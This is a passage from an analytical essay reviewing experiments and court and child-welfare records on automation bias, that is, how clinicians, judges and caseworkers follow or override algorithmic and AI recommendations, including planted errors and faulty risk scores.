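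Survey experiments also leave out the search for evidence. Participants are given the relevant facts on a page or two and cannot ring the school to find out more. The Dutch studies can measure how much weight people give a prediction, but not whether officials with more records available would check them.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow a recommendation more readily when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. In the second study, they varied the teachers' apparent ethnic background. Participants were more likely to act on a negative prediction when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

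If this pattern holds in real offices, a human reviewer could make a biased system worse. An official who questions low scores for majority applicants but accepts them for minority applicants will correct errors for only one group, though her overall override rate could look acceptable.

A simpler explanation, though, is that participants were more willing to dismiss minority teachers whatever the advice, and gave the prediction no extra weight. To rule this out, the experiment would have needed a group who judged the same teachers without a prediction. The minority teachers fared worse under either explanation, but the remedy would differ, because removing the software would not correct existing prejudice.

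The pattern did not recur among the civil servants in the third study. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the third study differed from the earlier ones in both its participants and its timing. Civil servants might have behaved differently from the public even before the scandal, and some may have guessed what a question about a minority teacher was testing. Without a comparable group of officials from before the scandal, nobody can separate these explanations.

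In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system showed a different kind of selectivity. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own judgement, and explanations of the recommendations did not increase their trust. This is reassuring if officers are good at spotting bad recommendations, but discouraging if the police force bought the system to correct their biases, since they would mostly accept recommendations that didn't change their decisions.

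*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission, reports an experiment with 1,400 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow recommendations from a discriminatory system as from a fair one, and their own biases still affected their choices when they used the fair system. The participants worked in the private sector, so the result may not carry over to civil servants who have just lived through a national scandal about an algorithm. But it does show that oversight by a professional is not enough to stop a system from discriminating.

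### Knowing a little about AI

Whether people follow a recommendation may also depend on how much they know about the technology. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simulated security task in which they identified aircraft with help from an AI system or a human analyst. Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

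Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with slight knowledge of a subject to overrate their grasp of it. If they are right, a half-day introduction to AI could make a wary caseworker more gullible. But they measured participants' knowledge instead of assigning it, so people who knew more about AI may have differed in other ways, such as education or enthusiasm for technology. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to give some caseworkers the course and others none.

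Their result also does not contradict the finding that experienced pilots showed more automation bias. Those pilots had spent years flying with automation that nearly always worked, so they had good reason to trust it and little practice at catching its failures. Experience with a particular system is different from knowledge of AI, and a caseworker can have either without the other.

### Missing managers

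These experiments isolate the effect of the advice, but their participants faced no caseload, no manager and no blame. A student who ignores a false directive does not have to explain herself, so she may override more freely than Beebe could. But she harms nobody if she misses a real event, so she may check less carefully than a nurse with a patient in front of her. We therefore cannot treat the laboratory error rates as a minimum or a maximum for real workplaces.

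Some of the missing conditions, such as time pressure, are easier to add to an experiment than others. Mosier describes a 2007 experiment in which pilots diagnosed a problem from cockpit information. When the indicators conflicted, they took longer and checked more. When they were also in a hurry, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. Lyell and colleagues found no such effect when they interrupted people who were prescribing drugs, so workload may do most harm when someone has to compare several pieces of evidence under a deadline.

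An employer's influence is harder to reproduce, although participants may bring some of it with them. In interviews after the hiring and lending experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even though no company was monitoring them. Experimenters could also imitate an employer's penalties by fining one group for every wrong decision and another only for wrong overrides. Before each decision, they could privately ask all participants how likely the recommendation was to be wrong. If the second group reported the same doubts as the first but overrode less often, the fines would have changed participants' decisions but not their beliefs about the recommendations.

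## Experiments with doctors and other clinicians

Radiologists, unlike the students who watch gauges in laboratory experiments, have spent years learning to make the same judgements as the software. Researchers have tested whether this training protects clinicians from bad advice, usually by mixing wrong recommendations with right ones. At one extreme, radiologists misread most scans when the AI was wrong, and at the other, dermatologists hardly ever changed their minds.

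### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

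| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Estimated total over the last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the two rates to the 28 correct suggestions and the 12 incorrect ones. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. Only the very experienced radiologists did at least that well. The others also gave a wrong rating on about a fifth of the mammograms with correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic could mean an unnecessary biopsy.

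The "AI" in this experiment was fake, so the researchers could choose which suggestions would be wrong and include enough errors to study. With a real system that was wrong on 3% of mammograms, each radiologist would have had to read about 400 to encounter 12 errors.

An experiment with a simulated system that is wrong 30% of the time cannot measure how much harm a real one would do. If inexperienced radiologists behaved the same way with a system that was wrong 3% of the time, they would get about 78% of ratings right, instead of 62%. But they might behave differently. Rarer errors could make them more trusting, and a real system may fail mostly on unclear images that radiologists also find hard.

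The experiment also did not include unaided readings for comparison, so the suggestions may not have caused all of these errors. Diagnostic Imaging reports that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged this limitation.

A smaller study, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, compared readers' performance with and without a commercial AI product. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with the software. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, an increase in omission errors.

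On 14 healthy cases that the software wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without, the opposite of what Dratsch's results might suggest. They may have found it easy to dismiss a mark they could inspect, whereas they had nothing to inspect when the software missed a cancer. However, readers would also have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women if they were less willing, for any reason, to recall patients in the second round.

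Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers examined the cases with missed cancers only slightly less closely, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain why detection fell so far. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and been reassured by the lack of a prompt.

Experience made a larger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI but only 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both with and without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the experiment is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias, especially as it affected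 Dratsch's experts.

### Doctors who mostly kept their own answers

The clearest evidence of under-reliance comes from Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They showed 223 dermatologists 24 images of skin lesions and asked how likely each lesion was to be malignant. The dermatologists answered on a sliding scale, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate, and had it give wrong answers on 5 of the 24 images.

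The dermatologists' accuracy rose by one percentage point, from about 64% to 65%, although they would have scored 79% by copying the AI. In 1,384 cases their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and they corrected their answer in only 139 (10%). In 569 cases they were right at first and the AI was wrong, and they gave up their correct answer in 82 (14%).

In cases where only the AI or the dermatologist was right, the AI was right 71% of the time, but the dermatologists adopted its answer in only 11% of those cases. On accuracy alone, they should have done so much more often, unless they could tell when the AI was wrong. They were no more likely to adopt its answer when it was right than when it was wrong, which suggests they could not tell well. They moved slightly further along the scale towards correct advice than towards incorrect advice, but mostly not far enough to correct a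 wrong answer. The scoring made that harder, because Küper and colleagues counted any answer near the middle of the scale as wrong.

Küper's data also show why the missing baseline in Dratsch's experiment matters. After seeing the advice, dermatologists were correct on 70% of images when the AI was right and 44% when it was wrong, a gap of 26 points. Before seeing any advice, they had already been correct on 67% of the first group of images and only 51% of the second, because the five images chosen at random for wrong advice happened to be harder. More than half of the gap therefore had nothing to do with the AI. Harder images could also explain some of Dratsch's 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists, but probably not all of it.

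Intensive care doctors also rejected most bad advice, in a much more realistic setting. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis. A screen then displayed an AI recommendation, which was safe for four patients and dangerous for two.

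Doctors said they would stop 83% of the AI's unsafe dose recommendations and 29% of its safe ones if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. The paper's abstract reports 92% for unsafe recommendations because it includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion, which is reasonable since a senior colleague would probably have caught the error. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior doctors.

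Several features of the simulation made the errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues warn that this may have led the doctors to reject more of them. Nobody hurried the doctors, and the researchers had told them that the system had not been tested on new patients as they came in.

In one of the two unsafe cases, the simulation also included a little social pressure. The nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind, but these changed the dose only 5% of the time. This is some evidence that doctors can resist a colleague who sides with the machine, but a nurse has little power over a doctor's career. By contrast, Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluids, had to resist the charge nurse.

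A recommendation may influence doctors even when they reject it. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in how much weight doctors gave to safe and unsafe advice when revising their own doses. A doctor could therefore refuse a dangerously high dose and still prescribe more than she had first intended.

### Time pressure and the pull of a number

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, and the estimate can affect later tests. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues had 28 trained pathology experts estimate this for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. In each round the experts judged half the images under a time limit.

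The AI improved their estimates overall. Rosbach and colleagues also report what they call a 7% automation bias rate, based on cases in which an expert was right alone but wrong after inaccurate advice. This is close to the 6–11% that Goddard and colleagues found in their 2012 review of medical studies. Some of the reversals might have happened without the AI, because pathologists do not always give the same answer when they estimate the same image again two weeks later.

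The time limit did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts also gave the AI's number more weight when they were in a hurry. This may help explain why earlier studies disagree about workload, since a researcher who only counts wrong answers could miss a clear effect of time pressure on the size of the errors.

Rosbach and colleagues also report an anchoring effect, because the AI's estimate influenced the experts' final answers nearly as much as their own first estimates did. But this is not clearly a bias. They note that moving about halfway towards independent, well-intentioned advice is generally rational, and that people usually move only about 30% of the way. Experts who gave the AI half the weight may have used it better than Küper's dermatologists did. The extra weight they gave it under time pressure is more worrying, unless their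 own judgement had also become less reliable, which would justify relying more on the AI.

### Plausible errors from a language model

A chatbot gives fluent reasons for its diagnosis, which may make a mistake harder to spot than a wrong number. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

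Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed set. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, and all six cases were about equally hard, the second group's top diagnosis was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

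Doctors could choose whether to look at the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average. The trial had no group without AI, so it compares bad advice with good advice, and doctors might also have scored below 84.9% with no advice. Every participant had taken a course on AI, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped, but it does show that doctors can still be misled by AI errors after taking one.

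Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses found that clinicians accepted an AI's recommendations at a high rate even when they could see how often it was wrong. Their pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), had 59 nurses and 9 physicians each judge 21 written cases. The AI's recommendation was right in 10 cases and wrong in 11. After each case, participants learned whether the AI had been right, and they won or lost points for their decision.

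The participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). They could tell the two apart to some extent, since 66% of their decisions were correct, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation and 52% if they had rejected every one. Their average trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the 21 cases, even though the AI was wrong more often than right.

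Participants reported trusting wrong recommendations less than right ones, by about 0.8 points on average. This difference does not show that they accepted advice they distrusted, as Melissa Beebe did when she followed an alert she thought was wrong. They may have strongly distrusted the wrong recommendations they rejected and fully trusted the wrong ones they accepted. The researchers would need to examine trust ratings for the accepted errors alone to find people who complied despite their doubts.

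The sample also limits what the pilot can show. An online survey company recruited the participants, and the researchers did not check their credentials. Most were nurses, and they had to accept or reject diagnoses, which nurses do not usually make.

### Outcomes that contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors who follow bad advice at first learn from what happens to their patients. The participants were 223 people who said they were physicians, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. This sample is unrelated to Küper's 223 dermatologists. Each participant treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision to give or withhold the drug, the participant learned whether the patient had recovered.

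The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
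| Useful drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Following the labels limited what the physicians could learn. In the first experiment they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about three untreated for comparison. They also withheld the drug from about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients. Since treatment raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, nearly seven fewer of these patients recovered per physician than if all 30 had been treated.

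In the second experiment, the physicians had better evidence but still misjudged it. They left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated, about 13 of whom would have recovered anyway, but rated the useless drug at 47 for that group.

Part of this error may have little to do with AI. In both experiments, the physicians' ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the recovery rate among treated patients. They may have reported how often treated patients got better and forgotten to compare them with untreated ones. That would explain why they overrated the useless drug, but not why they rated it 20 points higher for one label than for the other.

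Members of the public made the same mistakes in an earlier version of the experiment, in which the researchers did not attribute the labels to an AI. The label itself therefore seems to matter more than its source. In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI was more reliable did not follow its labels more closely than other physicians did.

Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have behaved sensibly. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and had no warning that the classification might be wrong. In their own work they rely on validated protocols, with good reason. This defence is fair for their treatment of the first few patients, but weaker for the ratings they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. In medical practice, learning from outcomes would often be harder, because doctors may wait months to find out whether a patient recovered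 and may never see what would have happened with a different treatment.

### Do explanations help?

Developers often add explanations in the hope that clinicians will notice when the AI is wrong. One common kind is a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 53 dealt with explanations or ways of communicating uncertainty. In 38 of the 53, researchers reported that these features made the AI easier to interpret and diagnosis more accurate. But 22, including some of the same studies, showed that some formats added mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much.

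Explanations can raise clinicians' average accuracy without helping them spot the AI's errors, by persuading them to accept more advice that is usually right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues tested heatmaps on 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, using an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations. Participants gave their own answer, then saw a heatmap, and later saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. The feedback generally made them more accurate, but not when the AI was wrong. It also did not help students on X-rays that showed an abnormality.

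The eye-tracking data from the intensive care simulation suggest one reason. Doctors looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more than at safe ones, but they did not spend more time on the explanations beside them or go back to the patient's chart or monitor more often. They apparently recognised an extreme dose from what they already knew. Only 19 of the 38 doctors had usable eye-tracking data, though, and an explanation might matter more when an error is subtle.

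An explanation can expose a mistake only if it looks different when the AI is wrong. A radiographer might notice an error if the heatmap is centred on the wrong bone. But if the AI has focused on the right area and mistaken a normal growth line for a fracture, the heatmap will highlight the growth line and may make the mistake more convincing.

### Doctors with AI against AI alone

Küper's dermatologists were less accurate with the AI than the AI was by itself. The same happened in a better-known trial of diagnostic reasoning, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), by Goh, Gallo and colleagues. Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 as well as their normal resources scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical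 Alignment of Medical AI* adds that doctors with GPT-4 were not significantly faster either.

Doctors who could use GPT-4 but scored 16 points lower than it did must have rejected, or failed to ask for, a lot of good advice. This is the opposite of automation bias. In Qazi's trial, by contrast, doctors adopted errors from a similar model. One difference is that Qazi's doctors had taken a course on AI and could consult recommendations already prepared for each case. The training and prepared answers may have made them use the model more, and so adopt more of its errors as well as more of its good advice.

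Generalising from results like Goh's, an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, quoted in Medical Economics, argues that when AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also beats "human-AI hybrids". The argument resembles Grove and Meehl's case for formulas and has the same weakness if doctors can recognise the system's mistakes.

Written cases favour the AI in this comparison. Everything relevant is on the page, so the doctor cannot notice a catheter or question a relative, and has little chance of finding the "broken leg", the decisive fact that the system lacks. In the intensive care simulation, by contrast, the AI alone would have given dangerous doses to a third of the patients, and the doctors would have stopped most of those doses. But the researchers chose that error rate, just as Küper chose an AI that was better than the average dermatologist. Simulations can show how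 doctors respond to an AI of a given quality, but not whether real systems are better than doctors.

Trials with real patients show that clinicians and software can work well together. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that emerged between screenings, which can indicate that radiologists missed something, were no more common with AI support. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found precancerous growths in 55% of patients when software pointed out possible growths, compared with 40% without it.

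These results do not contradict the mammography experiments. The software in MASAI may well have led radiologists to miss some cancers they would have found alone, while helping them find many more they would have missed. The trial was designed to count the total number of cancers found. It also changed how the hospitals organised the reading of mammograms, so we cannot tell how much of the benefit came from radiologists following individual suggestions. It did not test AI alone.

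Language models have had fewer tests in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not, to see whether doctors were adopting its assessments. The diagnoses, tests and treatment plans in the two sets of notes were barely distinguishable. This is good evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale. It is weaker evidence of what they would do with a wrong assessment, because a doctor who follows correct advice may write the same notes she would have written alone.

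Other trials have been more encouraging than Goh's. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks, and research suggesting larger gains when doctors are trained to use AI or work through cases with it. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models. With a more accurate one, a doctor loses more by ignoring good advice and gets less practice at catching the rare mistake.

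### Why the results differ so much

The experiments varied in how often the advice was wrong and in whether clinicians had to commit to an answer before seeing it.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | When participants first answered | What they did with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 | After seeing the advice | Rated 20–46% of these mammograms correctly |
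| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 | After seeing the advice | Accepted 50% |
| Küper and colleagues | 5 of 24 | Before seeing the advice | Gave up 14% of their correct answers |
| Festor and colleagues | 2 of 6 | Before seeing the advice | Did not stop 17% |

Clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice seem much harder to mislead, which would fit the earlier studies that McLaughlin and Spiess cite. But the last column exaggerates the difference, because Küper's 14% leaves out every case in which the dermatologist was already wrong, while Dratsch's figures include mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. By Dratsch's measure, Küper's dermatologists were right in 44% of the cases where the AI was wrong, almost the same as Dratsch's very experienced radiologists.

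How obvious each error is probably explains the pattern better than the overall accuracy of the advice. Choudhury's participants accepted half of an AI's errors even though they could see that it was wrong more often than right, while the dermatologists ignored most of the good advice from an AI they had been told was 80% accurate. An intensive care doctor can recognise a huge dose of a familiar drug at once, but a BI-RADS rating that is one category too high may look like a reasonable difference of opinion.

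Clinicians also resisted wrong suggestions best when they were doing their own job. The dermatologists were judging skin lesions and the intensive care doctors were treating sepsis, whereas most of Choudhury's participants were nurses judging diagnoses and Vinas's physicians had never heard of the disease. Within several of the experiments, more experienced radiologists were less likely to follow wrong suggestions, and more experienced dermatologists and pathologists relied less on the AI. Experience had the opposite effect on pilots, but they had gained it using reliable automation, while the clinicians had gained theirs mostly by doing the task themselves.

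Hospitals face a difficult choice about who should use the software. Clinicians with little experience gained the most from AI help in a meta-analysis by Krakowski and colleagues, cited by Küper and colleagues. But in Dratsch's study, the least experienced radiologists were also the most easily misled when the AI was wrong.

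## Decision records from systems in use

Experimenters plant errors in the advice they give, but nobody does that in a real courtroom. Court records usually contain a recommendation, a decision and sometimes the outcome. If a judge released a defendant who was rated low-risk, the records do not show whether she would have done so without that rating. Researchers therefore look for accidents or policy changes that gave similar cases different recommendations.

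### Finding a comparison in the records

The simplest approach is to compare decisions before and after a system starts making recommendations. This misleads if something else changed at the same time, so researchers also try to follow a group of cases that the recommendations did not cover. If decisions changed equally in both groups, the recommendations were probably not the cause.

Score cut-offs allow researchers to compare more similar cases. Suppose a system recommends release for defendants who score 13 or less. Defendants who score 13 and 14 are much alike, but only those who score 13 get the recommendation, so a sharp difference in release rates between the two groups suggests that the recommendation affected decisions. Anything else that changes at the same score could also cause the difference.

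Software faults and arithmetic mistakes sometimes attach a wrong score to a case, as an experimenter might do deliberately, and researchers can later work out the right one. Where a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, every judge sees a similar mix of defendants, so lasting differences in results probably come from the judges rather than their cases.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

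In August 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail of $7,500 for Keith White, who faced drug, traffic and gun charges. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). Kentucky had been trying to reduce the use of money bail since 2011, when a law made release without it the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider each defendant's risk level and to give a reason for departing from the default.

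In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), law professor Megan Stevenson compared decisions before and after the law. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median Kentucky judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time, and that judges varied widely.

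Judges could easily overrule the recommendation, and they often did. According to Albright, a judge only had to say a few words, such as "flight risk", to the court officer on the phone. Judges also faced no penalty for ignoring the risk level.

A simple before-and-after comparison is weak here because the law ran to about 150 pages and changed other things too. For many minor offences, it told police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest. Judges would then have seen fewer of the people they most readily released, which could make the recommendations look less effective than they were. Albright therefore excluded those offences and used defendants rated high risk, who got no recommendation, as a comparison group.

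Among defendants rated low or moderate risk, release without money bail rose from 31% to about 46%, with no similar rise among those rated high risk. The recommendation had a large effect, but judges still required money bail in more than half of the cases where the state recommended against it.

Albright's figure of a 30–40% increase for borderline cases comes from the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Kentucky's score added up points for twelve questions. A defendant with another case pending (7 points), a past misdemeanour conviction (2), a missed court date (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scored 13, which counted as moderate. A past felony conviction would have added one point and made the same defendant high risk. Judges heard only the risk level, so they could not distinguish a score of 13 from a score of 6, which was also moderate.

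After the law, defendants just on the moderate side of the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those just on the other side. Part of that gap came from the word "moderate", and part from felony convictions, which about 60% of defendants just above the cut-off had, compared with about 40% just below it. But the label and the difference in convictions both existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% on the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 who were released without money bail.

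Before the law took effect, judges could decide without hearing the risk level, so some of the 6.2 points might come from judges hearing it for the first time. Albright checked this at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides and only the label changed. The jump there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the label in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30–40%.

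Another check used defendants who were plainly low risk, with a misdemeanour charge and a score of zero. The label could have told judges little about them, yet the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%. This is good evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges, but it doesn't show whether they were influenced by protection from blame or by deference to the legislature.

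The blame explanation does not easily account for the later drift back. The legislature's recommendation still stood in 2016, so a judge could still have pointed to it when a released defendant committed a crime. Perhaps judges had learned that the public blamed them anyway, or a new law gets more attention than an old one. Kentucky also replaced its scoring tool in July 2013, just after Albright's data end, so the judges of 2016 were responding to a somewhat different system.

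### Why white defendants gained more

Before Kentucky's law took effect, Black and white defendants with the same risk score got lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants got it more often than Black defendants with the same score. In a 2024 version of the paper, Albright estimates that the recommendation made lenient bail more common for both groups, but the rise was 17.5 percentage points among white defendants and only 9.4 among Black defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because they had higher risk scores on average. The actual gap was 9.3 percentage points.

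Most of this difference, which looks like selective adherence, arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for all defendants. When Albright's analysis allowed for each judge responding differently to the law, the difference shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

Suppose, for example, that two judges each see 1,000 defendants who qualify for lenient bail. One has 50 Black defendants and follows the recommendation in 60% of cases. The other has 400 and follows it in 30%. Each treats Black and white defendants alike, but together they give lenient bail to 48% of white defendants and only 33% of Black defendants.

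Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political cover in racially mixed places. These places may also differ in other ways, such as how crowded their courts are. Whatever the reason, training individual judges to treat defendants alike would not close this kind of gap, but getting reluctant judges to follow the recommendation more often might.

### Do judges' overrides improve decisions?

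Kentucky's records show that judges often overruled recommendations, but not whether they were right to, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020.

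The court assigned cases to whichever judge was on shift, which was close to random, so Angelova and colleagues could compare judges to estimate the missing outcomes for defendants who were not released. Suppose one judge releases 80% of defendants with low scores, and 12% of those released miss court or are rearrested. Another judge releases 90% of a similar group, and the figure is 14%. If the trend continues, the figure would be 16% for a judge who released all of them.

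They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 83% of defendants, they compared her decisions with a policy of releasing the 83% with the lowest scores. Otherwise a lenient judge would look bad at predicting misconduct merely because she was willing to accept more of it.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest beat it. Nearly seven in ten would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Meehl's "broken legs", the unusual facts that justify overriding a prediction, therefore seem to be real, but most of these judges did not recognise them reliably.

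The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement and more often set conditions such as drug treatment. The worse judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

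In a survey, the worse judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The judges may be wrong about their own reasons, but their answers agree with the pattern in the records.

"Misconduct" here includes new arrests, which depend on where police patrol, but the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates. A more important limit for other settings is that these judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything decisive. Judges who question defendants at length might decide better, or might just form more misleading impressions.

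Judges in this city overrode more than half of the algorithm's recommendations to detain, but only about 12% of those to release. If they followed the algorithm mainly to avoid blame, we would expect them to have followed recommendations to detain more often than recommendations to release. They may have thought the algorithm's threshold for detention was too strict, and the law required them to release most defendants. Even so, they often took risks they could have avoided by following the algorithm.

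### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers receive reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to screen each case in, meaning that the county should investigate it. Software gives them a risk score. For some time, the software miscalculated some of the inputs because of a fault, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, compares the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

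Among cases that appeared on screen with the same low score, workers screened in a larger share of those whose correct score was higher. If they had relied on the displayed score alone, that share would have been the same whatever the correct score was. They must have been using other information, either from the call or from the county's records.

Workers also investigated around 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed scores. Some scores were so high that workers needed approval to screen the case out. They screened in 66% of these cases and screened out the rest. They were more likely to screen a case out if the correct score would not have required approval.

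This is strong evidence against complete deference, but it does not show that the wrong scores were harmless. Suppose workers investigate 40% of cases that correctly show a score of 5, and 55% of cases that show a 5 but should show a 15. They have noticed something about the second group, but if they would have investigated 70% of it with the correct score on screen, the fault still left 15 in every 100 of those cases without an investigation. Measuring the display's influence requires comparing cases with the same correct score, because comparing cases with the same displayed score reveals only the judgement workers kept.

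Mistaken recommendations can change decisions in other settings. Albright cites a study of American sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence and that errors in either direction affected the sentences judges imposed.

Allegheny's workers corrected scores that were too low more consistently than scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers clearly corrected overestimates only among the highest scores. Workers may have been cautious, since failing to investigate a child in danger is usually worse than making an unnecessary visit. Fear of blame would produce the same pattern. The need for approval does not explain the pattern well, because it applied to the highest scores, where workers did correct overestimates.

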